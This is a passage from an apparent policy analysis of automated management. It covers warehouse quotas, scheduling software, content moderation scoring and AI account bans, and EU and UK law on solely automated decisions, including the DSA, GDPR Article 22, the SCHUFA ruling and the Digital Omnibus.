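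A small trial gives more direct evidence about changing the work itself. In spring 2021, an Amazon warehouse in Washington state moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. The Senate HELP Committee reports, based on Amazon's documents, that musculoskeletal injuries, such as strains and damaged discs, fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260 at first, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered one site for about three months, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Another internal project, Elderwand, estimated how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. The committee criticizes Amazon for not adopting that limit, while Amazon says a pilot showed that forced breaks to enforce it did not work.

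Amazon has also won in court. Washington's labour department had cited the company for exposing workers to ergonomic hazards, but after six weeks of testimony a judge threw out the citations, ruling that the department had not proved the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal. The ruling shows how hard it may be for a regulator to prove that a particular speed is dangerous, even with the company's internal studies in evidence, but it doesn't prove that the pace is safe.

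None of this research compares targets set by software with the same targets set by a person. If fear of a warning makes people rush, a warning that a manager has carefully reviewed could do as much harm as an automatic one.

### The French limit on measurement

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, objected to the measurements behind the targets. It inspected two Amazon warehouses in 2019 and later fined the company's French logistics arm €32 million for "excessively intrusive" surveillance. According to Brussels Signal (2024), the measurements included how long a scanner had been inactive and how quickly a worker scanned items. CNIL also considered it excessive to keep all the data and statistics on every employee and temporary worker for 31 days.

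Amazon called the findings factually incorrect and appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*. The court cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land reports that it overturned key findings and held that some of the real-time productivity tracking was lawful.

An employer that may not record idle minutes can't enforce a limit on them, so a rule about what employers may measure can remove a target without mentioning it. The appeal shows that this approach is uncertain, because a warehouse needs scans to find its goods, and a court then has to decide how much more the employer may learn from them.

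### How a forecast becomes a rota

Scheduling software sets the hours people must work. In shops and restaurants, it typically uses past sales to predict how busy each part of the day will be. It then calculates how many staff are needed and fits individual shifts to that number.

Suppose a shop expects 120 customers between five and six in the evening and 60 in the next hour. If a cashier can serve 30 customers an hour, the shop needs four cashiers and then two, so the software ends two shifts at six. If the software lowers Thursday's forecast on Wednesday because of rain, it may cancel one of Thursday's shifts. The shop saves the wages, but the cashier loses the income and may already have paid for childcare.

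A rota is an order, because an employee who doesn't turn up faces discipline. Software can also produce a rota that cuts a worker from 30 hours a week to 18. No human would call that a sanction, but it harms her more than a formal warning would.

A store manager can usually change the draft rota. But if head office holds her to a wage budget based on the same forecast, she may approve the rota without thinking it is a good one.

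*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) reports on an experiment at the clothing chain Gap that tested what happens when managers work to different instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores in the San Francisco and Chicago areas to a set of new practices and compared them with the other nine. The trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016, according to UChicago News. In the 19 stores, shifts had fixed start and end times, and employees' shifts varied less from week to week. The design also included a core group of part-time staff.

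Bauld (2018) reported that the first results showed a 7% rise in median sales and a 5% rise in labour productivity. The later article in *Management Science* gives a smaller effect on sales. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* summarizes its findings as a 3.3% increase in sales and a 1.8% saving in labour, which together make up a 5.1% productivity gain. The researchers attribute the gain to greater effort, less lateness and better retention of experienced staff.

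Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of shops that chose their own schedules, but the experiment covered only one chain and had just nine stores in the control group. Managers in the treated stores could often increase their staff's total hours slightly, so part of the gain in sales may have come from having more staff working. The result weakens the claim that shops must use unstable schedules to match staffing to customer numbers. It cannot show whether software or managers make better schedules, because the researchers changed the kind of schedule workers received but left managers in charge of it.

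### Limiting the demand

Laws on warehouse quotas and shift schedules take the same approach as the Gap experiment. They limit what employers may demand through a quota or schedule, but let them choose whether a person or software sets it.

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in 2022. It requires large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing which quotas apply to them and what can happen if they fall short. The law also forbids quotas that prevent workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following health and safety rules. The time it takes to walk to the toilet counts as part of using it, so the law is directly relevant to cases like the 34-minute warning. By the end of 2024, four states required employers to disclose quotas, according to the Senate HELP Committee. A federal bill described by Senator Markey's office (2024) would extend such protection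 nationwide.

AB 701 defines a quota as a standard of speed or output that a worker can be penalized for missing. A similar test separates an order from advice. The definition applies whether the employer uses AI, simple software or a supervisor with a stopwatch.

The main dispute has been over what counts as a quota. In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it had no "fixed quotas". A worker can lose her job for missing a target that depends on how fast her colleagues work, even though the figure changes from week to week and can't be given in advance. To avoid this dispute, drafters could define a quota to include a ranking against other workers.

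The fine shows that a regulator can enforce the duty to disclose, but not that the law has slowed the work or prevented injuries. The ban on unsafe quotas is harder to enforce because someone has to prove that a given speed is unsafe, which Washington's labour department tried and failed to do under a different law.

Fair-scheduling laws are easier to enforce because they set numbers that anyone can check against a dated rota. Oregon's law, which covers large employers in retail, hospitality and food service, first required seven days' notice of schedules (The Penny Hoarder, *This Study Says Giving Workers Steady Schedules Can Increase Retail Sales*) and has required 14 since July 2020. After the deadline, an employer who cancels hours generally owes the worker half the lost pay, and one who adds time or moves a shift owes an extra hour's pay. A cashier on $16 an hour who loses a five-hour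 shift at short notice would receive $40.

A scheduling program can take such a payment into account. Once a late cancellation costs the shop $40 instead of nothing, the program will propose fewer cancellations, without a human having to review each rota. Oregon also lets employees decline hours that were not on the original schedule, so the employer can only request those hours.

Seattle has a similar law. In *Improving health and economic security by reducing work schedule uncertainty* (2021), Harknett, Schneider and Irwin compared service workers there with workers in other cities before and after the law took effect. Schedules in Seattle became more predictable, and workers reported better sleep, greater well-being and more economic security. These are workers' own reports, but the comparison with other cities makes it less likely that a general improvement in the labour market explains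 them.

### Where a human signature falls short

The Senate committee endorsed both the quota bill and the No Robot Bosses Act, a federal bill that would stop employers from relying exclusively on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. California's SB 947 also concerns who makes such decisions.

Amazon's written procedure at JFK8 would already have met a simple requirement for human approval. A manager spoke to the worker, human resources staff approved the warning, and some employees could appeal, but none of them could change the 30-minute threshold. Most people who fear a warning never receive one, because they hurry or put off going to the toilet, so a law that applies only when the employer issues a sanction does nothing for them. A limit on the quota applies from the start of the shift. Approval can also come too late to help with schedules, since a manager who signs one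 on Wednesday night for Thursday morning has given the worker no more notice than the software would have.

Limits on quotas do little about mistakes in individual cases. Even under a reasonable quota, a worker can appear to fall short because a faulty scanner failed to record half of their work. The Senate HELP Committee found that Amazon had dismissed injured workers who were on approved medical leave, often because its time-tracking systems had failed. A person who checked the leave records before each dismissal might have saved their jobs, which no quota law would have done.

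## Content moderation: software that directs moderators and suspends users

Content moderators decide whether posts on platforms such as Facebook and TikTok break the law or the platform's rules. Many work for outsourcing companies, where software sends them posts, times their decisions and scores their work, much as scanners do with Amazon's warehouse workers. Platforms also use software to remove posts and close accounts, often with no moderator involved. A ban on AI authority would affect both moderators and users, and their interests can conflict. A law that required a person to review every sanction against a user would create many more moderation jobs.

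### Queues, timers and accuracy scores

A moderator typically works through a queue. The software shows her a post, she picks a label such as "harassment" or "no violation", and the next post appears. Moderators in India told a researcher at the University of Queensland (2025) that they routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which left 15 to 20 seconds for each. They often chose whichever decision took the least time.

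An auditor measures a moderator's accuracy by judging a sample of the moderator's items again, and the score is the share on which the two agree. Outsourcing companies advertise their results. Sutherland's *Social Media Giant Gets 60% Faster Moderation & 98% QA Accuracy* mentions a target of 98%, while Conectys had a target of about 92% for one client and reached 94.69%. TELUS Digital's *Strengthening a global social media giant’s brand reputation* reports an average score of 89%. These are marketing figures and the companies may count errors differently, but they suggest that many moderators would miss a target of 95%.

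Moderators can lose their jobs for missing a target. In 2019, Newton reported in The Verge that Cognizant, which moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona, could fire moderators after a handful of errors a week. Moderators who checked TikTok videos for the outsourcing company Teleperformance in Colombia told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) about pay of $10 a day, punitive deductions and extensive surveillance.

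The outsourcing companies Teleperformance and Sama made bonuses of up to 20% of moderators' monthly salary depend on "achievement of set targets", but their contracts did not specify the targets. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues report this in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026), for which they helped five workers in Kenya and Nigeria use the GDPR to request their records from the companies. The workers said they never saw their scores, and some received no bonus despite meeting their targets. One worker received a performance rating of 0 and a pay rise in the same review. Five workers are too few to represent the industry, but the contract terms come from the companies' own documents.

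### Twenty audited decisions a day

Suppose an employer requires 95% accuracy from a moderator who judges 400 items a day, and an auditor checks 5% of her decisions, or 20 a day. One disagreement leaves her at exactly 95%, and a second lowers her score to 90%. If the employer calculates the score over a five-day week, the auditor checks 100 of her 2,000 decisions, and a sixth disagreement puts her below the target.

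With samples this small, chance affects whether a moderator meets the target. If disagreements occur at random, a moderator who would agree with the auditor on 97% of all her items misses the target in about 8% of weeks. Over twelve weeks, she has a 64% chance of missing it at least once. A moderator who would agree on exactly 95% misses it in 38% of weeks.

Auditors can also misapply the policy. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, treat subjective judgement and bias as a problem among auditors as well as moderators. If an auditor misapplied the policy 3% of the time, a moderator who never misapplied it would still miss the target in 8% of weeks.

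This gives her a reason to predict the auditor's answer instead of judging the post. Say she thinks a comment should stay up because it's a joke between friends, but expects seven auditors in ten to call it harassment. If an auditor checks it, leaving it up has a 70% chance of counting against her and removing it has a 30% chance, whatever her own view. Her employer penalizes her for disagreeing with the auditor, so by the test used earlier, the auditor's expected answer is the real order, even though she officially applies the platform's written policy.

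*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), a study of people who label data, found similar behavior among workers on online platforms. Their groups circulated guides to help members stay close to the majority's answers, because the platforms' algorithms treated those answers as accurate. The outsourcing company iQor advertises coaching software that flags "judgment drift" among moderators before it becomes a pattern.

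Platforms have a good reason to want moderators to agree, since users should get the same answer whichever moderator sees their post. The scoring does more harm when the right answer depends on context, as with sarcasm, or a slur that members of a group use among themselves. Some companies let moderators dispute an auditor's mark, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that such disputes took up time and contributed to a "rancorous atmosphere".

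A law that only required a human decision would change little here, because a person already marks the sample and a manager can sign the dismissal. Limits like those on warehouse quotas would do more. A law could set a minimum time per item, require a larger sample before an employer may discipline a moderator, or give moderators the right to see their scores and the auditor's reasons.

### Confirming the software's label

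Software can also label a post first and prompt the moderator to confirm or change the label. Suppose the employer keeps the 95% target and the auditor agrees with the software on 96% of items. A moderator who confirms all 400 labels without reading the posts will finish early and score 96% on average, but she will miss about 16 labels that the auditor would reject and that her job is to catch. If she reads each post and changes the labels she thinks are wrong, she works more slowly and is marked wrong whenever the auditor agrees with a label she changed.

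Legal scholars Griffin and Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that giving overworked moderators more automated decisions to check will mostly produce rubber-stamping, meaning approval without real examination, partly because people tend to defer to software. Rubber-stamping can also pass a model's mistakes on to later models, because companies train them on moderators' decisions.

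### Replacing the moderators

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is removing people from many of these decisions. In March 2026 it announced that AI would do more of the enforcement of its rules. By June, about half of the review requests that once went to people went to large language models, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The company aimed to automate at least 90% of reviews in some categories by the end of the year.

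Meta gives accuracy as its reason, saying its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. The 13% is relative, so if people get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the software would get 87 wrong. Human reviewers may also be easier to outperform if they have only 15 to 20 seconds per item, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the software would do against people with time to think.

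Averages can also hide weaknesses. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one employee describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

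TikTok is also cutting moderators as it moves to AI-first moderation, and dismissed workers are fighting the decision, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). A ban on automated management of moderators would not protect these jobs. It might even speed up the cuts, because human moderators would become more expensive to manage and TikTok could still replace them with AI.

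### Automated sanctions against users

A platform also has authority over its users, who can lose posts, visibility or their accounts if they break its rules. For people who earn money through a platform, losing an account can do as much damage as it does to an Uber driver. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026 Meta marked the accounts for deletion, alleging fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case, which the New York Times first reported.

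The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to explain content moderation decisions to users and send the explanations to a public database. In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contained 3.8 billion decisions from the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms had fully automated 43% of them.

That percentage is weak evidence about social media. According to Maynard, who has analysed the database, Google Shopping accounts for most of the entries, almost all of them for product listings that it removed from its marketplace. *Trading nuance for scale*, a 2025 study of 439 million decisions by eight very large platforms, found that the platforms enforced the vast majority automatically.

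Some automated suspensions have been conspicuous mistakes. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement against President Trump, during a national day of action. The account disappeared for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not use it for several hours. Meta first blamed unusually high activity. The next day it said its security systems had reacted to a tool, built on Anthropic's AI model Claude, that was reading profiles and posts in rapid bursts. It apologized, according to Business Standard's *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026).

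Less prominent users may wait much longer. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. In Germany, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes suspensions without clear reasons that often affect queer and progressive accounts, which has led critics to accuse Meta of censorship. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation, has "due process concerns" about account bans, according to *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026).

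None of these cases provides an error rate. Meta also points out that its older tools, not its new AI, closed the five accounts the Times asked about. That is a fair defence of the new models but not of automatic suspension, since the older tools did that too.

### The right to complain to a person

The DSA lets platforms automate the original moderation decision but restricts how they handle complaints about it. Article 20(6), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires platforms to decide complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified staff, and not by automated means alone.

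Griffin and Stallman argue that the law does not require a person to review each complaint. They say that "supervision" can mean oversight of the whole process, and that the law's preamble requires human review of complaint-handling "systems", not of individual complaints. They propose that policy experts examine representative samples and correct the software's recurring errors.

But Article 20(6) itself applies to "decisions", which the paragraph before it describes as the reasoned decisions that platforms send to complainants. That wording supports the view that a human must take part in each case. *Rights without reach* (2025), a report by HateAid, a German organization that supports victims of online abuse, also interprets Article 20(6) as a complete ban on purely automated decisions about complaints.

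Griffin and Stallman also consider human review of every contested decision impractical, but the cost looks manageable for very large platforms, even if the following estimate is low. These platforms decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025, or about 246,000 a day, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. A reviewer who spent 12 minutes on each could decide 40 in an eight-hour day, so all the platforms together would need about 6,200 reviewers on duty. Facebook alone has 15,000 moderators worldwide, according to Verfassungsblog. The total leaves out 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which did not disclose outcomes, and more users might complain if they could count on reaching a person.

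Platforms' compliance is harder to verify. HateAid reported illegal posts to five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025 and filed 134 complaints about the results. In 2024, TikTok took exactly 30 minutes to process 76% of HateAid's complaints, so HateAid infers that the process was automated. That is plausible, but TikTok might also release human decisions in half-hourly batches. X decided 88% of complaints within an hour and says that people review all of them. HateAid's sample is small and unrepresentative, and response times can't show whether a person or software made a decision.

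Reversals provide better evidence that complaining helps. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the rules took effect, and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard found that TikTok reversed 46.2% in the second half of 2025, while YouTube reversed 9.6%. YouTube may make fewer mistakes, or it may reject complaints more readily. Software could have produced the reversals too, so they do not establish that Article 20(6) works.

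Large platforms must also pay for annual independent audits. The accounting firm KPMG found that Article 20 was among the articles with the most negative audit opinions, although the article contains duties besides human supervision. Some audits judged platforms by benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

A user who loses an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body, whose decisions are not binding. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 14,000 requests about account suspensions, and more than 5,000 fell within its remit, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). By March 2026 it had reviewed the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases, because the platforms would not or could not supply the content for the others. It overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine.

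The centre may rule for the user by default when a platform sends it nothing, and such rulings made up 72% of its decisions. In Maynard's analysis, dispute bodies decided 85.5% of cases against the platforms, but default rulings probably inflate that figure. As in the drivers' lawsuits in Amsterdam, a right to human review depends on the company handing over its records.

### What a ban on automated sanctions would do

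Platforms have good reasons to remove posts automatically. A fraudulent advertisement can cheat people while it waits for human review, and requiring that review would make victims of abuse wait longer for help. No workforce could read everything that people post, but a law could let software search for violations and require a person to approve each removal. If each person reviewed 400 items a day, approving all the decisions in the EU's database would take about 53,000 people on duty every day.

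Those people would have to look at the material. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reports that former moderators who worked for Sama on its contract with Meta have been diagnosed with work-related post-traumatic stress disorder. Sama rejects the allegations about its working conditions and says that it invests in wellness programmes. When software recognizes an exact copy of a known child abuse image, a human check would add almost nothing, but a general ban on automated sanctions would still require a moderator to view it.

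Unless a general ban covered reduced visibility, it would also give platforms a reason to push posts down users' feeds instead of removing them, much as a delivery app can withhold good orders instead of suspending a courier. Users would find lower placement harder to notice and challenge than removal.

The case for human decisions is much stronger for permanent account closures. Griffin and Stallman propose that anyone who loses all access to a platform should be able to appeal to a person and communicate with them, with possible exceptions for spam and duplicate accounts. A platform could still suspend an account at once and have someone examine it before making the closure permanent. Meta has already promised quick reviews to a few important customers. After Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, the company said that a person would review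 any automatic restriction on their campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours, according to Wallace.

Ordinary users would need reviewers with enough time to read their appeals, but the DSA has almost no rules on moderators' workloads, pay or working conditions. If reviewers had to handle 1,500 items a shift, as the Indian moderators did, they would have about 19 seconds for each appeal. A law that allows only people to close accounts would therefore also need to limit how many cases each reviewer handles.

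## Europe's ban on solely automated decisions

Users can complain under the Digital Services Act only after a platform has acted, whereas data protection law restricts the automated decision itself and applies to employers as well as platforms. The current restriction is Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Uber drivers relied on in Amsterdam, but the idea is almost fifty years old.

### From the French courts to the GDPR

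In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed a French government plan, called SAFARI, to link official files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to a data protection law in January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's conduct on automated processing that profiled that person. Public authorities and private bodies, including employers, could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for their decision.

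Under the 1978 law, a judge could not base a ruling even partly on a computer's profile of someone, however carefully the judge had studied it, but an employer could rely on a profile as long as it was not the sole basis for a decision. Later European laws applied the weaker rule for employers to everyone. The 1978 law also let people learn and challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

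Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the rule to all member states. It covered decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated a person, and its first example was "performance at work". The European Commission had warned when it revised its draft in 1992 that people might give too much weight to a computer's seemingly objective answer. The article did little to prevent this because it applied only to solely automated decisions, and a manager who defers to the computer has still taken part in the decision.

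The directive also left unclear whether it banned such decisions or only gave people a right to object. Britain chose the second reading in its 1998 Data Protection Act, under which people had to write to an organization to stop it from making decisions about them by computer alone. Workers had no reason to do this if they didn't know they were being evaluated by software.

### The elements of Article 22

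The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article applies to any software that processes personal data, whether or not it is AI.

The GDPR does not define "decision". A published rota or a locked account clearly counts, but for years lawyers disagreed about scores.

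Companies most often dispute the phrase "based solely". Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee routinely confirm the software's output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam appeal court reasoned similarly when it found that the role of Uber's staff was little more than symbolic.

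A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or contractual position. The guidelines' examples of similarly significant effects include being denied a job or put at a serious disadvantage.

The elements apply to three steps on the ladder as follows:

| Element | Shift assignment | Warning | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Yes, once the employee has to work the shift | Yes, if the employer treats it as issued | Yes |
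| Based solely on automated processing | If software publishes the rota, or a manager approves it without real power to change it | If software sends it, or a manager signs without examining the case | If nobody examines the case before the job ends |
| Legal or similarly significant effect | Rarely for one shift, probably for a lasting loss of hours | Disputed, but likelier for a final warning | Yes, because it ends the contract |
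| Most plausible exception | Necessary for the contract | Necessary for the contract, though the case is weak | None in most workplaces |

Warnings are the hardest case. A good argument for treating a warning as significant is that it can make a worker's job much less secure. At Amazon's JFK8 warehouse, for example, a worker on a final written warning faced dismissal for another 30 minutes off task at any time in the next 12 months. An employer can respond that a warning changes nothing on the day it arrives.

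Article 22 allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes them and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse it.

The contract exception depends on how strictly one reads "necessary". The authorities read it narrowly in their guidelines, so an employer must show that no less intrusive method would work. A company that fits 500 people into a weekly rota might be able to show this, but it would be much harder to show for dismissals. Amazon dismissed five or six people a week for low productivity in Baltimore, and a few managers could have examined every case.

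A stricter rule applies to sensitive data such as health and trade union membership. An employer needs explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, to let software alone make decisions based on such data. A score that counted sick leave against workers would probably break this rule.

An employer that relies on consent or the contract must also let the worker obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the outcome. These safeguards can come after the decision. They could save the job of someone whom software has wrongly dismissed, but they come too late for most last-minute shift changes.

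### The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a consumer, known as OQ, because of a SCHUFA score. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act, and OQ sued. A court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

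SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because any harm to OQ came from the bank's independent decision. The Court rejected this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), its first ruling on the scope of Article 22 according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. It held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability. SCHUFA produced that probability automatically, and the effect on OQ was significant because a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court. A score therefore counts as the decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

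The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and so owed OQ no explanation, while the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

The judgment also settled the old question of whether Article 22 applies only when someone objects. The article uses the word "right", but the Court read it as a prohibition in principle that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. The article's structure supports this reading, because it lists the only situations in which automated decisions are allowed, and that list would make little sense if they were allowed until someone objected. An employer without a valid exception is therefore in breach from the first automated dismissal, even if the worker never learns that software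 made the decision.

The Court did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. According to the law firm Michalsons, the Court returned the case to the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

### A manager who agrees 97 times in 100

Suppose a logistics company buys a "misconduct risk" score from a software vendor. Over a year, the vendor marks 100 of the company's employees as high risk. A manager receives each name and fires 97 of the employees. The vendor says it supplies only information, and the company says a human made every decision.

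Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the vendor's score is probably the decision, because a bad score almost always leads to dismissal, and dismissal terminates a contract. The three exceptions show that the manager could refuse to dismiss someone with a bad score, but the banks in SCHUFA could also have lent to people with poor scores.

The company's best reply is that 97% agreement doesn't prove that the manager relied on the score. He might have spent two hours on each file, interviewed the employee and found misconduct in 97 cases because the score was accurate. A regulator could test this by giving him comparable files without the scores. If he still recommended dismissal in about 95 of 100, the score would have little effect on his decisions, but a drop to 40 would mean that most of his recommendations depended on it. Without such a test, the main evidence would be his notes and the time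 he spent on each file, as it was in Amsterdam.

The judgment gives no percentage at which a company starts to draw "strongly" on a score. A manager who follows the score in 70 of 100 cases might be judging each case himself, or might be deferring to the software whenever he is busy.

It is also unclear how the ruling applies to software an employer builds itself. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and part of the Court's concern was that the person might get an explanation of the score from neither. An employer that builds its own score can explain both the score and the dismissal, so a court might examine only whether the manager's review was meaningful. But workers would then have less protection from a score their employer built than from an identical one it bought, which is hard to justify.

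Many workplace vendors also have a different legal role from SCHUFA. SCHUFA decided how to use people's data, which made it a "controller" responsible for complying with Article 22. A vendor that only runs software on an employer's instructions is usually a "processor", and most of the responsibility stays with the employer. The ruling's reference to contracts is also open to interpretation. Dismissal terminates a contract, and a court might say that assigning shifts implements one, but a warning is harder to classify.

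### What an explanation must contain

The Court returned to credit scores in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result, and it objected that the answer would reveal trade secrets.

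The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. An agency might instead explain how different personal data would have changed the outcome. When a company claims trade secrecy, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't automatically exclude trade secrets from the right to an explanation.

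For a worker, a useful explanation might be that her score would have stayed below the dismissal threshold if she had been late twice in March instead of four times. She could check the four dates against her own records and find that a faulty clock had wrongly marked her late on two of them. The explanation would not help her argue that dismissing someone for four late arrivals is too harsh.

The GDPR guarantees an explanation only for decisions that Article 22 covers. If a manager takes a meaningful part in a dismissal, the worker may lose her right to learn how the software scored her, even if the score influenced the manager. Unions therefore have a reason to argue that a decision was solely automated even when they don't want to overturn it.

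### Britain's replacement

Britain kept a version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British Article 22. The new text defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". When organizations judge whether involvement was meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how much the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

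The Act also removes most of the ban. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, an organization no longer has to rely on a contract, a specific law or explicit consent to automate it. The organization must have an ordinary legal ground for using the data, tell the person about the decision, and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

British law is now clearer than EU law about whether a token human sign-off counts as human involvement, and it permits more decisions with no human involved. An employer could let software dismiss someone for low productivity and offer a review afterwards. Employment law would still restrict this, because employees protected from unfair dismissal can challenge a dismissal that didn't follow a fair procedure. Platform workers generally lack that protection, so the change matters more to them.

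This approach concentrates human attention on disputed cases. If software issues 1,000 decisions and 50 people object, reviewers can spend twenty times as long on each objection as they could if they had to approve every decision. But people who are wrongly dismissed may fail to object because they don't know their rights, have already found other work, or expect the company to confirm its own decision.

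### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to data laws that includes a new version of Article 22. Its stated aims are legal clarity, lower compliance costs and innovation (European Commission, 2025).

The new Article 22 would allow a decision based solely on automated processing only if one of the three existing exceptions applies. It would also change the contract exception so that a decision could be "necessary" even if a human could have made it.

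EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the first change turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission. This mostly changes the emphasis, because "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" have the same consequences when the conditions are the same. However, courts might interpret exceptions to a ban more narrowly than conditions for a permission.

The looser test of necessity matters more at work. At present, an employer who automates dismissals has to explain why managers couldn't review five or six cases a week. Under the new wording, automation could be allowed even if managers were able to review those cases. The employer would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract. If two automated systems were equally effective, the employer would have to choose the less intrusive one, but would not have to compare either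 with review by a manager.

The Commission's argument is reasonable, because a human could take almost any decision given enough time, so a very strict reading of the contract exception would leave it covering almost nothing. An online lender can't promise an answer within a minute if an employee has to read each application. This supports automating loan approvals and perhaps rotas, where speed and volume matter, but a dismissal is seldom so urgent that nobody can look at it first.

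EU governments have been cautious about changing Article 22. The first draft from the Council of the EU, which represents them, appeared to drop the change to the article's structure, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's June 2026 draft again describes the article as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble keeps the looser test of necessity.

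The package would also affect how workers obtain evidence. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company might use that wording against a driver who wants records for a lawsuit over pay. The June draft would instead require the company to show that the person intended to abuse the right. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that finds the Commission's proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The concern is well founded, because Uber's drivers built much of their case on access requests.

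Critics also dispute the procedure. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, argues that the Commission used a fast process meant for technical amendments, without a comprehensive impact assessment, and that a court could annul the result. By contrast, in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the employers' group Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) calls the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in the wrong direction.

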